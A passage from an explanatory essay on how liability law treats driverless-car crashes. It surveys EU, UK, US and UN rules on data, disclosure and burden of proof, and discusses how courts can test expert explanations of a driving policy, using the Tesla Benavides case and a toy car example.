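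Part of the gap probably does remain. In the ITU's scenario, a driverless car hits a girl, Molly, with no witnesses. Strict liability or insurance could pay for her injuries, and investigators could find and repair the fault. Her parents might still want someone to blame, and there might be no one who did wrong. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) describes this mismatch between people's desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. We can't test for it with Katy or Benavides, because each had a human at the wheel.

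Explanations can also create new responsibility. Once an engineer fits a decision tree to the toy car and finds the rule "at night, brake below 15 m", the company can no longer claim it didn't know about the rule. A liability rule that punishes only known dangers might therefore lead a cynical company to avoid looking for them.

### What current law asks carmakers to provide

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, reduces that incentive because liability does not depend on what the manufacturer knew. The Directive expressly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive generally still applies to cars sold earlier.

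A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but two of the directive's articles make this easier.

Under Article 9, once claimants have shown that their case is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present it in an easily understandable way. For the toy car, that could mean a readable summary of its night tests instead of sensor logs.

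Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

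The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, give the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty. Under the recitals, claimants do not have to explain the system's characteristics to show that this difficulty exists. The law therefore deals with the lack of an explanation mainly by shifting the burden of proof. A manufacturer that wants to rebut a presumption then has good reason to produce its own explanation and the tests that support it.

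The directive also differs from Florida law on shared fault. Tesla owes 33% of the compensatory damages in Benavides because the jury assigned it 33% of the fault. Under Article 13, a third party's part in causing the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. For the same losses, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the full $129 million, though it could then seek a contribution from the driver.

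The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, but it does not cover driving policies. Article 86 applies to decisions in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and the Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle-approval rules.

The government aims to bring Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard applies to driving in general, so a company cannot meet it by explaining individual decisions. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is largely immune from prosecution for how it drives. A company takes on responsibility for the system and commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they require.

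The Act also creates incident inspectors with powers to obtain evidence. Their task under the Act is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. This follows the practice of air-accident investigation, where people tend to speak more freely if the investigator is not looking for someone to blame. An inspector might well commission counterfactual tests of a driving policy, but a court would have to decide separately what the results meant for liability.

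In the United States, defect law comes mainly from the states, but much of the data comes from filings that federal rules require. Under a standing order that NHTSA last amended in June 2025, companies must report certain crashes if an automated or driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact. The report must describe what happened, but it doesn't have to explain what led to the network's output. A recall filing comes closer to an explanation because the company must describe the defect, as Waymo did for its school-bus recall.

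Federal rules also specify what an event data recorder must store if a car has one, including speed, braking and how far the driver pressed the accelerator. The original rule covers the five seconds before a crash, and a December 2024 rule will extend this to 20 seconds. In Benavides, McGee's car displayed an important warning, that cruise control would not brake, 66 seconds before the crash. Even a 20-second record would have missed it, and the jury could learn of it only because Tesla's own logs went back much further.

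United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, deal more directly with who was driving. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant human supervision. It requires a recorder that stores when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version at the time of each event. Regulation 160 separately covers crash recorders.

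| Rules | Records or data | Explanation of a network's decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Disclosure by court order | Not required, though evidence may have to be understandable |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Data for regulators and inspectors | Not required as such, though inspectors can investigate one |
| US crash reporting and recorder rules | Crash reports; recorder data | Not required |
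| UN Regulation 157 | System status, overrides, software version | Not required |

This preference for records makes sense because a pedal position or a software version is easier to check than an account of a network's reasons, and it can be used in several competing explanations. But records of system status would not reveal the toy car's night rule. Someone has to run the policy to find it, and none of the recorder rules guarantees that an injured person's expert will get a working copy.

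### What a court should ask of an explanation

American courts can already judge an explanation of a driving policy under the Daubert standard, which has federal judges check whether someone has tested an expert's method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and whether the field accepts it. In Benavides, Judge Bloom excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla's use of "beta" software was risky because Moore's only basis for it was the assertion that it "speaks for itself". Courts should also exclude a heatmap if no one has tested its faithfulness.

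In Benavides, Tesla's expert tested the warning and braking systems of three other 2019 cars to show that none would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs objected that the tests used no Tesla, that the test road had no T-junction or stop sign, that some tests took place in daylight, and that none had the driver-assistance features switched on. The district court ruled that all the tests had to be "substantially similar" to the crash, meaning close enough for a fair comparison on the point at issue.

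Explanations need the same check, which makes the validity region a legal question. If the toy car's maker offers a surrogate with 99% fidelity as evidence that its car brakes whenever it should, the court should ask how many test states involved an obstacle at night at around 20 m/s. If none did, the 99% figure is no more relevant to the crash than daytime tests on a different road.

The expert must also have tested the release that was in the car. Carmakers could make this easy to prove by storing a digital fingerprint of each release, including any smaller onboard model and any layer that checks its output. If the policy uses random numbers, the expert should disclose those too.

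Courts should ask for the test set, not just the score. The other side can then count the night-time states, check whether 300 tests were really 300 frames from one drive, and see whether any edited images look unlike a real road. The other side also needs to know which tests the expert ran and left out. An expert who tries ten baselines for a Shapley attribution and shows the jury only the most helpful result misleads them, even though that result is accurate.

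Courts should consider who produced an explanation when deciding how closely to examine it, but the source should not automatically determine whether it is admitted. The manufacturer usually knows the system best and has the most to lose. Tesla's pedal data in Katy matched what the NTSB later reported. In Benavides, Marquette University Law School notes, there were suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Tesla said its failure to hand over evidence earlier was a mistake and not deliberate, according to Fortune (2025). An outsider cannot easily tell whether a manufacturer's evidence is accurate and complete, so the best safeguard is to let the opposing expert rerun the analysis on the same software, under a confidentiality order if necessary.

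Courts should take particular care with a driving VLA's written reason for its action because it resembles testimony. A log entry such as "slowing for the pedestrian" proves that the model wrote those words, and perhaps that it detected a pedestrian. Because such text may be only weakly connected to the trajectory, a court should not accept it as the reason for the action unless tests with the pedestrian removed support it.

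For the toy car, a useful expert statement could be as short as this: "In the release installed on the night of the crash, on dry roads in the dark, at speeds from 5 to 25 m/s, the car does not brake for a stationary vehicle until it is within 15 m. Both parties' experts ran 3,000 independent approaches, spread evenly over those speeds, and found no exceptions." By the rule of three, the court could take the rate of exceptions within that range to be below about 0.1%. It would also know that the statement covers a crash at 20 m/s into a stalled van, but not one in the rain.
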